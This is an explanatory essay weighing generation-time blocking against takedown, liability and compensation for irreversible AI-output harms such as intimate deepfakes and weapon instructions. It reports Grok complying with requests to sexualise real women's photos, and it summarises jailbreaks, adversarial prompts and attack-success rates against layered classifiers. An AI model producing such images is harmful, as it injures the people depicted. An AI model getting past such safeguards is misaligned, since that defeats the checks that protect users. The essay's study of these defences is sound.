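# Irreversible harms from AI output: blocking at generation compared with takedown, tracing and compensation

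## What cannot be undone, and the points at which it can be stopped

Some outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems do irreversible harm, meaning damage that no later action can repair because copies persist, knowledge has spread or the injury itself is permanent. Examples include a fake nude picture that strangers have copied and a method for making a weapon that a reader has learned. Developers, online platforms and legislators have two broad ways of dealing with such outputs. Generation-time blocking stops a model, or the service around it, from producing or returning a harmful output. Downstream remedies act after the output exists, by removing it, catching copies of it, tracing its maker, compensating the victim or punishing the offender. How much weight each approach should carry depends largely on what cannot be undone and when it becomes too late to stop it.

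### From request to redress

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X that her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that other users were asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI supplies to X, to alter the photo so that she wore only a bikini. She assumed the bot would refuse, but it complied. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating on the platform, along with many of other women.

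Intimate deepfakes are sexual or nude images or videos of a real person that someone makes or alters with AI without that person's consent. Somebody could step in at several points between the first request and any redress, and the available measure changes from one point to the next.

The chain begins before the request, when a would-be harasser looks for a tool. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind intimate deepfakes, including search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment processors. Any of those companies can decline to list, advertise or serve an undressing app. Yukari's harassers did not have to look for a tool, because it was already part of the site they were using. Once a request arrives, the operator can screen it with a classifier, a separate model that scores requests or outputs as harmful or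 harmless. The operator can also close the account of a user who keeps asking.

Generation-time blocking includes refusal in the strict sense, where the model itself declines the request, and the use of a classifier to catch the finished picture before the service returns it. Both can make mistakes. For example, it would be over-refusal to block a swimwear shop's legitimate request to edit photographs of its own consenting models. If the picture goes through, the generator can still help a later investigator by adding a watermark, which is a hidden statistical or visual signal that makes the output recognisable, or provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to the file about how, and with what tool, someone made it.

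The next point is first release, when an output reaches someone who can copy it, use it or pass it on. On X, this happened at the same time as publication, because Grok posted its pictures directly in the public comments. With an undressing app, first release happens when the user uploads an ordinary photo and gets a file back, even though nobody else knows the file exists. Blocking at generation has to succeed before first release, and every later measure is a downstream remedy.

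Platforms can use hash matching to detect copies of known harmful images. They compare a perceptual hash of each upload, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits the image, with a list of fingerprints of those images. Somebody must already have found an image for its fingerprint to be on the list. Hash matching may also miss new variants. When Yukari protested on X, a crowd of copycats asked Grok for even more explicit pictures of her, and a fingerprint of the first picture might well not match a newly generated one.

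Victims often find out by luck. Yukari found out within a day because the requests appeared in her notifications. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* (2026) describes how Kylie Brewer found out from strangers, who messaged her about an account in her name on the subscription site OnlyFans, and from a friend who had seen the pictures. Automated systems search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or AI-generated. One of them, Project Arachnid, crawls the web and keeps sending removal notices to the companies involved for as long as an image stays online. Where no such system is searching, victims have to search for the images themselves. One survivor told the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that survivors should not have to spend more than two hours every day searching for their own abuse.

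A victim who has found an image can ask for a takedown, the removal of content by a host or search engine after a report. In the United States the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force for platforms since May 2026, gives them 48 hours from a valid notice to remove the image. Redress comes last, as compensation for the victim or punishment for the offender. It usually requires knowing who the offender is, and even that may not be enough. The Minnesota Legislature's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos* reports that a man turned private Facebook photos of some 80 women, including Megan Hurley, into pornography. Hurley and two of the others had known him for years. She gave the images to her local police and the FBI, and told legislators that the law as it stood offered "no path to justice". Part of the reason is that the federal Act's criminal penalty applies to distributing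 such images but not to creating them, as Harlan, Jo and Crockett point out in *Mapping the Burden*.

### Copies, knowledge and lasting injury

Images persist because each deletion removes only one copy. Most of the requests that Reuters counted were gone from X within 90 minutes, but anyone who had saved a resulting picture by then would still have it. Before she campaigned for an Australian law on removal notices, Noelle Martin asked sites to take down deepfakes of her. She told Fortune (2023) that some never answered and that others removed the material, but she later found it up again.

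Suppose fifty people have each posted a copy, and the victim has a 95 percent chance of getting any one posting removed, independently of the rest. The chance of removing all fifty is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, and independence is a simplifying assumption. Copies on private phones and hard drives make the problem worse, because no host can take them down and any one of them can be posted again.

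The spread of dangerous knowledge can also be permanent. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the company can delete the conversation and close the account. But a reader who has understood the instructions still knows the method and can explain it to others in different words, which no list of fingerprints would catch. Nobody is likely to file a report either, because the people at risk don't know they are in danger. Deaths can still be prevented, because the reader needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers or police may intervene before an attack.

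Harm can also continue after its cause is removed. Intimate deepfakes are too recent for anyone to know how their victims fare after decades, so the closest evidence comes from adults whose sexual abuse or exploitation as children involved images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors* (2024) surveyed 281 survivors. Of the 135 who said whether they worried about someone recognising them from the material, 100 did. Eighty-two respondents had been recognised this way, and 78 of them then suffered further harassment or abuse. *The complex experience of child pornography survivors*, by Gewirtz-Meydan, Walsh and colleagues, found that nearly half of an earlier convenience sample of 133 adult survivors worried all the time that people would recognise them or think they had taken part willingly.

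A more representative sample gives a lower figure. In *Persisting Concerns About Image Exposure Among Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Exploitation*, Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 154 people aged 18 to 28 from a national panel in the United States, who reported 189 separate incidents from childhood. The researchers asked how concerned they were now that friends, partners or employers might learn about the images, or that they might meet someone who had seen them. For 26 percent of incidents, respondents were "somewhat" or "very" concerned about at least one of these, which the researchers counted as high concern. An earlier Canadian survey of 150 survivors found a much higher figure, around two thirds. Finkelhor and colleagues think this is because it recruited through organisations that help victims, which people with more widely spread images and more worries are more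 likely to contact.

The worried and the unworried differed mostly in what they believed had happened to the image. Of those who knew it had been publicly posted, 86 percent had high concern, compared with 7 percent of those who believed it had not. That gap is very large, even for a small sample in which fewer than half of the people invited took part. It gives some support for stopping an image before anyone posts it. It is weaker evidence about takedown, because believing that an image never went online is different from having watched it go up and come down.

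Interviews suggest why the second person may not become as calm as the first. Participants in *All of Me Is Completely Different*, a 2020 interview study, described the mere existence of pictures as a kind of ticking bomb, and were anxious whether or not anyone had shared them. One woman never went back to a job after a colleague recognised her from videos online. *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, a 2026 review, found a theme of permanence in all nine studies from which it took qualitative data. A victim in one of them said, "You can delete it, but it's never fully deleted." The fear seems to grow out of uncertainty about who kept a copy, which a takedown notice cannot resolve.

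Nearly all of this evidence concerns childhood abuse, mostly with camera-made images, so the percentages should not be applied to adults and deepfakes. Finkelhor and colleagues intended their question about images taken or made without permission to include deepfakes, but they give no separate result for them. The testimony from Minnesota is consistent with this evidence, though it includes only three accounts. Molly Kelley stopped going to work in person. Jessica Guistolise had to tell her employer's human resources staff about the images and expects to do so in every future job. Hurley fears that a stranger will run a reverse image search and turn up at her workplace.

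### Degrees of irreversibility

The damage may be irreversible for Guistolise, as she said, but harms of this kind vary in how far they can be undone. An image is close to recoverable if only its maker holds it, on a phone that the police have seized. An image on one small site may be too if the host acts before many people have seen it, but not after a week of reposting. Dangerous knowledge also varies in how much harm it adds. A vague outline that any textbook contains adds little, but the one missing step in an otherwise complete method could add a great deal.

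Fear can also fade with time. Finkelhor and colleagues excluded people who believed their images had never gone online and looked at the remaining 105 incidents. Of those where the abuse had happened within the past three years, 73 percent involved high concern, compared with 29 percent of those where it was older. The decline was not uniform, since most of the eight people whose abuse had happened 13 to 15 years earlier were highly concerned. Help with removal may ease the burden even when it cannot remove every image. One survivor credits Project Arachnid with letting her or him "in a way, move on", because the constant searching could stop. This is a single testimonial chosen by Project Arachnid, but it fits the survey evidence that what people believe about their images matters. Irreversible harm is therefore better understood as the damage that remains after every remedy has been tried,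 and a remedy that leaves some of it behind can still be worth having.

### The wrong of making the image

Part of the damage may be complete before anybody else sees the picture. In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn (2025) argues that producing an intimate deepfake wrongs the person in it, whatever happens to it later. Benn starts from ordinary photography, where consent to sex is not consent to being recorded, so a hidden camera wrongs the couple it films. Benn thinks people have a claim over a photograph because they are recognisable in it and because it has a material connection to them, as a trace of their presence before a lens. Retouching the photograph does not remove that connection, and adding sexual content to an innocent photo turns it into pornography, which requires a consent that the subject never gave.

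Most people think it permissible to imagine an acquaintance naked, which makes it harder to explain why generating a deepfake of them would be wrong if it is never shared. On Benn's account, the difference would be that a fantasy produces no image and uses no photograph of the person. A critic can answer that the real wrong lies in distribution, because of what other people are led to see and believe, and that a private deepfake is mainly a risk because it could easily be shared. Benn also concedes that the connection between the person and the image can be weak, as when a single pixel of someone's photo supplies a skin tone.

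The dispute affects the choice of defence. If Benn is right, even an instant and perfect takedown comes too late for the first wrong, which only a measure that acts before the image exists can prevent. If the critic is right, blocking at generation is a precaution against release and should be judged by how likely release is. British law favours acting early. On 6 February 2026, regulations from the Ministry of Justice (2026) brought into force offences of creating a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, and of requesting one.

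### Who can block

Whether anyone can intervene at generation depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the xAI model that generates Grok's pictures are all hosted. The operator can read requests, add a classifier, retrain the model or withdraw it. Ding and colleagues stress that one model can be reached through several interfaces and that closing one leaves the others open, so the operator has to cover them all.

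An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux are examples. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but whoever runs it decides whether a classifier checks them and can train the model further to remove the refusals. According to Ding and colleagues, people have fine-tuned these two models into tens of thousands of variants designed for intimate deepfakes. Releasing such a model is irreversible, as with a picture, because the developer can take down the original file but cannot reach the copies. Open-weight models also complicate any ban on a hosted tool, because some of its users may go elsewhere. This movement of harmful activity to another site, tool or model is called displacement.

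## Why irreversibility favours prevention, and when it does not

The fact that a harm is irreversible does not by itself justify blocking it in advance. Road deaths are irreversible, yet nobody has to approve each car journey. Drivers need a licence, and after that the law relies mostly on the threat of fines, prison and lawsuits. Lawyers and economists have spent decades working out what else matters, mostly for accidents, pollution and property, and much of their reasoning applies to AI output.

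### When the threat of paying is enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), the legal economist Shavell compared two ways of controlling a dangerous activity: liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and safety regulation, which makes them follow set rules whether or not harm occurs. Shavell named four factors that decide between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Blocking at generation works like safety regulation, even when a company adopts it voluntarily, because it applies one rule to everybody before harm occurs.

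The provider's limited knowledge weakens the case for blocking. A user who asks for a nude picture of someone knows whether that person agreed, while the provider sees only a photograph and a request. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, argues that the less the state knows about an act, compared with the person doing it, the later the law should step in, because harm that has already happened is evidence that the act was dangerous. A developer, however, can test what its model is able to produce, which few users or officials can do, though it cannot foresee what each user will do with the result.

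The case for prevention is stronger when people who cause harm have little money or are hard to identify. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the expected payment by someone who causes harm as q × min(h, y), where h is the harm, y is what the person owns and q is the chance of a lawsuit. In an invented example, an intimate deepfake does damage that a court would value at $100,000, its maker owns $10,000, and one victim in ten manages to find and sue the maker. The expected payment is $1,000, or 1 percent of the harm, because the maker's limited assets and the low chance of a lawsuit each reduce it by a factor of ten. For injurers who are hard to identify, Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, suggests multiplying damages by 1/q to make up for those who escape. In this example, that would raise the judgment to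 $1 million, but the expected payment would still be $1,000 because the maker owns only $10,000.

A large developer is easier to find and has more to lose. If it had to pay for each deepfake its service produced, it would have a good reason to install filters even if no rule required them. That reasoning fails for a biological attack, which could do more damage than any company could pay for. Lawyers would also struggle to prove which chatbot, textbook or website had supplied the missing step.

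Running costs can favour either prevention or compensation after harm. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits use up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. But lawsuits follow only when harm has occurred, whereas prevention costs something every time anyone acts. Shavell notes that putting a police officer in every car would be an extremely expensive way to stop bad driving, while a fence around a reservoir may cost much less than catching the people who pollute it. A filter on a hosted model examines every request, like the officer, but it is software on servers that already handle the request, so it should cost far less to run. Its main drawback is likely to be the legitimate work it blocks.

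Punishing the act itself is a middle course between blocking it and waiting for harm. In one of Shavell's examples, an act is worth 50 to the person doing it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only when harm occurs will not deter anyone who owns less than 500, because their expected loss is less than the 50 they gain. A certain penalty of 100 for the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50. The British offence of creating an intimate deepfake takes this approach, since it applies even if nobody shares the picture. But prosecutors still have to find out who made it, and the lower threshold in Shavell's example depends on the penalty being certain.

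Shavell's model usually favours using both regulation and liability. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous parties from harmless ones has to set one standard for all of them, which makes the harmless take too much care and the dangerous too little. Over-refusal is the AI version of this problem. Liability can lead some dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires, so the standard can be looser than it would be alone. But if the probability of being sued (q) or the injurer's assets (y) are low enough, Shavell finds that liability adds nothing to regulation. An anonymous user with few assets is close to that extreme, but a big developer usually is not, which suggests combining regulation with liability for big developers.

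Irreversibility is not one of Shavell's four factors. His reasoning is about deterrence, and the threat of having to pay damages can make a driver careful even though no payment brings anyone back to life. But irreversibility makes the consequences worse when deterrence fails. The owner of a broken window can get a new one, while a victim whose picture is on hundreds of phones has to live with it.

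### Permission first or payment afterwards

Even a perfect compensation system would not protect the victim's right to refuse. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must get the holder's agreement at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's agreement if they pay an amount set by a court or other public body. If the entitlement is inalienable, the law forbids its transfer even when both sides want it.

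Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law doesn't simply let a robber pay for what he took. Some robbers escape, but even if the police caught every one, an official valuation would only approximate what the thing was worth to its owner, so a robber's willingness to pay that amount would not show that he valued it more. They are firmer about bodily integrity, and reject any attempt to weigh the cost of a rape to the victim against its benefit to the rapist. They say criminal penalties include an "undefinable kicker", an extra amount that discourages people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

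Drivers are under a liability rule because they cannot negotiate in advance with a pedestrian they hit by accident. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake has chosen the subject and could have asked for consent, so a property rule fits much better. If damages were the only remedy, harassers could in effect make intimate deepfakes of anyone at a price set by a court.

Other outputs fit an inalienability rule. Nobody can license CSAM, because a child cannot give valid consent and a parent cannot give it on the child's behalf. Licensing instructions for a biological weapon would require the consent of everyone at risk. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a sale of land to a polluter that would injure many neighbours. They argue that if the full price of those injuries is more than anyone would pay, the law should bar the sale, because setting up a system to value each injury would be wasteful. They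 also mention future generations who may inherit environmental damage that "they are powerless to reverse".

These categories settle who decides, but not whether enforcement should come before or after the harm. A property rule protects a homeowner's right to keep burglars out, and it is enforced by prison sentences as well as locks. Calabresi and Melamed give good reasons for a veto over one's own sexual image, but the case for enforcing that veto with a filter depends on how weak later sanctions are. Against anonymous users, they are often very weak.

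### Irreparable harm in court

Judges face a similar problem of timing with preliminary injunctions, which are orders that bind a party before the court has decided who is right. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a case about Navy sonar, a judge must consider whether the claimant is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, which side would suffer more, and what serves the public interest. In a passage that Brown and Fazio quote, the majority rejected a lower court's standard as too lenient because it required only a possibility of irreparable harm.

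Irreparable harm is broader than irreversible harm, since it usually means that money would be an inadequate remedy. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts as irreparable losses that nothing can restore, losses for which the available remedy is not enough, and losses where outsiders may never know whether it is enough. Victims who cannot find out who kept a copy face the third kind.

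Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to stop one side from destroying the court's options while the case continues, for instance by tearing down a disputed house or exporting a disputed Vermeer. Bray says judges should weigh the downsides of doing nothing, the downsides of acting, and the prospect of learning more about both as the case goes on. Bray also warns judges against zero tolerance of harm in the meantime.

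A judge cannot issue an injunction against a single picture that a chatbot will post within seconds, because an injunction requires a defendant and some time. A court can, however, order a company to stop offering a service. A filter is fast enough to block the single picture, but it acts without a hearing, so the *Winter* standard is a useful check on its design. Blocking is hard to justify if irreparable harm is only conceivable, though mass death may be an exception. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends special precautions against worst cases, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

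### The value of waiting

Economists can quantify the value of being able to learn more before deciding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when its future value was uncertain and development was permanent. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. All three found that waiting has extra value, because people can use what they learn only if they have not already built.

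Suppose a new AI capability yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 40 in every period when people can use it. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is dangerous, even if the developer has not released it. Release in the first period is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average. The outcome in the second period depends on whether the developer can take the capability back.

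| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdrawal possible | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Release now, withdrawal impossible | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If withdrawal is possible, the developer keeps the capability available in the 80 percent of cases where it turns out to be safe, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Releasing now is then worth 10 in total, compared with 8 for waiting. If withdrawal is impossible but the danger is the same, the second period is worth only 2, as the first was, so releasing is worth 4 in total and waiting is twice as good.

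If nobody learned anything, waiting would be worth only 2, the value of releasing blindly in the second period. Economists call the other 6 quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

With these payoffs, irreversibility changes the decision only when the chance of danger is between one in seven and one in four. Below that range, the developer should release the capability even if it can't be withdrawn later, and above it, the developer should wait even if it can.

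The result also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original analysis assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. If people can only discover the danger by using the capability, they learn nothing by waiting, and even an irreversible release is better than waiting, by 4 to 2. A small trial might do better than either. If a developer gave a tenth of users access on its own servers, and this revealed whether the capability is dangerous, the trial would be worth 0.2 in the first period and 8 in the second.

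Withdrawal in this example only prevents future harm, and the 40 lost in the first period stays lost. The same is true of hosted image generators, because the operator can switch one off but cannot recall the pictures it has already made. We also don't need further study to know that undressing a stranger without consent is wrong. Option value is therefore a weak argument for blocking intimate deepfakes. Ineffective sanctions and the right to refuse are better grounds. Option value is a much stronger argument for caution about a new and poorly understood capability, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

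### Lost benefits also stay lost

Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time only runs forwards. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an oil project leaves people without the oil when they would have used it. For AI, this objection to prevention is strongest in medicine. If a model refuses to help with research on a virus and a vaccine arrives a year late as a result, the deaths in that year are as irreversible as deaths from an attack.

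Including this objection in the worked example may reverse the result. Waiting already gives up the first period's yield. Suppose the delay also cut a safe capability's yield in the second period from 10 to 4, perhaps because the outbreak it could have helped with was nearly over. Waiting would then be worth 3.2, less than the 4 from an irreversible release.

Sunstein finds two distinct ideas in the word "irreversibility". One is option value, which can justify paying extra to keep choices open. The other is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything offered in exchange. Sunstein adds that this difference does not make what is lost infinitely valuable, and that it recommends a way of thinking more than any particular policy. Losing control over one's own sexual image seems to be a loss of this second kind. That is a reason not to treat it as interchangeable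 with a minor convenience for a thousand users, though it cannot settle how many wrong refusals would be too many.

A better reply to the tennis example is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. When a filter blocks a harmless request, the user can usually rephrase it, appeal or find another tool, though this takes some time. Someone harmed by the release of an image has no comparable remedy. But this reply is weaker when the user has fewer alternatives, and someone with an urgent medical question may have none.

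### Censorship before publication

Free-speech law has long favoured punishment after publication over prior restraint, an official ban before publication. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone described press freedom as the absence of prior restraints, and accepted that publishers might be punished afterwards. This preference makes practical sense because at a trial after publication the court can examine the actual words, the speaker can raise a defence, and the public can judge whether the prosecution was fair. A censor decides in advance, often in private, and is blamed more often for letting something through than for blocking something the public never saw. An AI filter shares most of these faults. It decides in a moment without hearing the user, and if it wrongly stops a satirist from drawing a president as the emperor with no clothes, the cartoon is never made and nobody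 can defend it.

The same tradition makes an exception for some irreversible harms. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a newspaper, but suggested that in wartime a government could stop the press from revealing when troopships would sail. When the government tried to block publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Instructions that would let a novice make a biological weapon might meet that demanding standard, but most text that merely sounds dangerous would not.

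Even a justified ban on publication may not keep information from spreading. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The judge reasoned that wrongly banning the article would hurt press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed similar information.

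A private provider's refusal to generate content is not a prior restraint in American law, because the First Amendment restricts the government. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private organisation is not bound by the First Amendment merely because it runs a forum for other people's speech. Official pressure can change this. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court treated a state commission's veiled threats to book distributors as an unlawful system of prior restraint. A statute that bans a type of image and punishes offenders afterwards is not a prior restraint in the classic sense, though it must still pass other constitutional tests. A law that forced providers to screen requests in advance would be easier to challenge as a prior restraint.

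The legal answer leaves the worry about private power unresolved. A user who is refused can still write or draw without the model. But if most people come to write with a few companies' models, and those companies all refuse the same things, their policies could narrow public debate much as a censor would. That risk is a good reason for providers to block narrowly, publish their rules and let users appeal, but a weaker reason for them to produce a nude picture of a private person who objects to it.

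### What a toolmaker can know

Critics of blocking think that an AI provider often cannot tell a legitimate use from a harmful one, because the difference lies outside the request. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose. These critics see the provider as being in much the same position as a camera maker, who cannot tell whether a couple agreed to be photographed and whose camera nobody expects to check. Shavell argues similarly that if the state cannot tell who will threaten people with a gun, it may be better to punish those who do than to stop everyone from carrying one.

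Comparing the provider to a camera maker misses two differences. A hosted service sees every request, so it can notice an account that has asked to undress forty different women, which no camera maker could. It also makes the sexual content itself rather than recording a scene. For some outputs, such as sexual images of a child, no purpose the user gives can make the request legitimate.

For everything in between, the provider can justify blocking a request without being certain that it is harmful. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, h the harm if the provider complies, f the fraction of that harm that remains after every later remedy, and b the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate user. Blocking does more good than harm when p × f × h is greater than (1 − p) × b, or equivalently when p is greater than b / (b + f × h). If the harm is 50 times as large as the benefit and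 no remedy works (f = 1), the provider should block any request with more than about a 2 percent chance of being harmful. If remedies repair nine tenths of the harm (f = 0.1), the threshold rises to about 17 percent.

In the most precise sense, irreversibility favours prevention because it lets a provider act on weaker suspicion. But acting on weaker suspicion also means refusing more innocent people. With a threshold of 2 percent, as many as 49 out of 50 people whose requests only just meet it could be innocent. That might be tolerable if they were asking for nude edits of photographs of real people, but not if they were nurses asking about a dose.

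### Where the argument holds

Blocking does better than later remedies only if those remedies would leave serious damage behind and the threat of punishment or payment is too weak to prevent most of it. The provider must also be able to recognise harmful requests without stopping too much valuable work. And the block must reduce the harm, which it won't do if the user gets the same thing elsewhere. If four in five blocked users found another tool, the benefit of blocking would shrink to a fifth, and the 2 percent threshold would rise to about 9 percent. Delaying a whole release also requires that someone can learn about the danger during the delay.

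Intimate deepfakes on a hosted service meet these conditions fairly well, apart from the doubt about displacement. Their makers are hard to find and often unable to pay, copies survive takedown, and a request to undress a real person is usually recognisable. Weapon instructions meet the first two conditions even more clearly, but legitimate biologists ask many of the same questions, so the provider has to look for the specific steps that add most to the danger. A false claim that a local restaurant has rats is a poor candidate for blocking. The owner can reply and sue, a correction may repair most of the damage, and a filter cannot reliably check whether the claim is true.

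## How models refuse or block harmful output

A provider can block a harmful output only if some part of its service detects that the request or the result is harmful. Hosted services usually have several checks, and each uses different information. Two requests show the differences. In one, a man uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague to an image generator and asks to see her in less clothing. In the other, someone asks a text model for a step in making a chemical weapon.

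### The photograph

The model's training images partly determine what the man can get from it. The 2019 undressing app DeepNude could not make images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women, according to Ding and colleagues. Developers of general-purpose generators therefore try to keep explicit material out of the training data. OpenAI uses classifiers for this, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public account of that generator's risks and safeguards.

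Filtering the training data affects a model's output for every user, but it is imprecise. Models have produced CSAM even after their developers filtered the data, probably because a model can combine what it learned from separate images. A useful image generator must also be able to depict bodies in order to draw a swimmer or a medical diagram. Filtering matters most for open-weight models because their users can remove every later safeguard.

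In ChatGPT, a language model checks the man's request against OpenAI's policies before it reaches the image generator. This check should catch an open demand to undress somebody, but it may miss a request that sounds like fashion editing. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined about 1,500 public conversations on X in which Grok had sexualised a real person. About 20 percent included a request for a new pose or camera angle, and 15 percent a request to change the material or make it more transparent. A fashion photographer could make the same requests with the consent of the person pictured.

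If the request passes, a separate safety model checks the text and the uploaded photograph together, and can block the request before an image is generated. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it. This second check can catch a sexual image that came from an innocent-sounding request, but only if the classifier uses a sensible definition of sexual content.

Classifiers can disagree widely about whether an image contains nudity. *TEA* (2026), a paper on training nudity out of image generators, ran two classifiers on the same images, which the open-weight model FLUX.1-dev had generated from adversarial prompts. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, classed 67.9 percent of them as nudity. LlavaGuard, which rates the whole picture against a safety policy, classed 11.5 percent that way. Some of the images that NudeNet still flagged after the retraining showed clothed people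 with bare shoulders or midriffs. A service that relied on NudeNet would therefore block many ordinary photographs of people in summer clothes. Relying on LlavaGuard instead might let through pictures that the people in them would find humiliating.

A company can avoid some of these judgements with a product rule. In January 2026 xAI announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Such a rule applies whether or not the subject consented, so the company does not need to find out, but it also blocks users who do have consent. The service must still detect whether a picture shows a real person.

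OpenAI tested its checks together on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. The service blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, and another 10.4 percent led to a harmless picture. The remaining 0.52 percent produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. That share was 1.04 percent for a related model and 2.07 percent for the previous generation.

The result is good, but the test was small. The percentages are consistent with one, two and four failures in a set of 193 prompts, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in how often the models showed unsafe images. The test prompts were also fixed in advance, while a determined user can keep trying new ones. The card gives no rate for legitimate requests blocked by mistake, so the trade-off between safety and overblocking can't be assessed from it. OpenAI has since released a newer version, ChatGPT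 Images 2.6.

### The weapon question

For text, too, a developer can leave dangerous documents out of the training data, but much of the chemistry behind a weapon is also in textbooks that pharmacists need. The next defence is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The model can consider the whole conversation and answer the harmless part of a question. However, people find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request that get past the model's safeguards.

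Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added separate classifiers to deal with jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers used software to translate, paraphrase and disguise them. They trained one classifier for requests and another for answers on the results. If a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples.

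After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. An image service can check a whole picture before showing it, but a chatbot usually shows text as it is generated, so the user may already have read part of a harmful answer when the classifier stops it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which at first looked like a successful jailbreak of the whole system.

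Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed on a sample of requests written by hired attackers. Attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14 percent against one with refusal training. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5 percent. The attackers had reworded their questions to seem harmless, so the small drop from refusal training shows little about how a trained model handles someone who asks bluntly, as most people probably would.

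### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. The balance depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful.

Suppose a text service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. These invented figures show what one classifier might do at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
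|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Medium | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Low | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

At the medium threshold, the classifier blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. But there are so many more harmless requests than harmful ones that more than nine in ten of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong.

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 15 more harmful requests and refuses 900 more harmless ones. If a harmful answer does 50 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, the change prevents damage equal to 750 wrong refusals but adds 900, so the provider should keep the high threshold. Lowering it from medium to low is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than about 2,250 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people may well be that bad, but few other outputs are.

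On a service where abuse is common, a larger share of the same classifier's refusals would be correct. Fontana and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the public conversations in which Grok made an image produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. If 3 percent of requests were harmful, the medium threshold would block 28,500 of the 30,000 harmful requests in every million and wrongly refuse 970 others, so 97 percent of its refusals would be correct. If blocking then drove abusers away, harmful requests would become rarer and a larger share of refusals would be mistakes.

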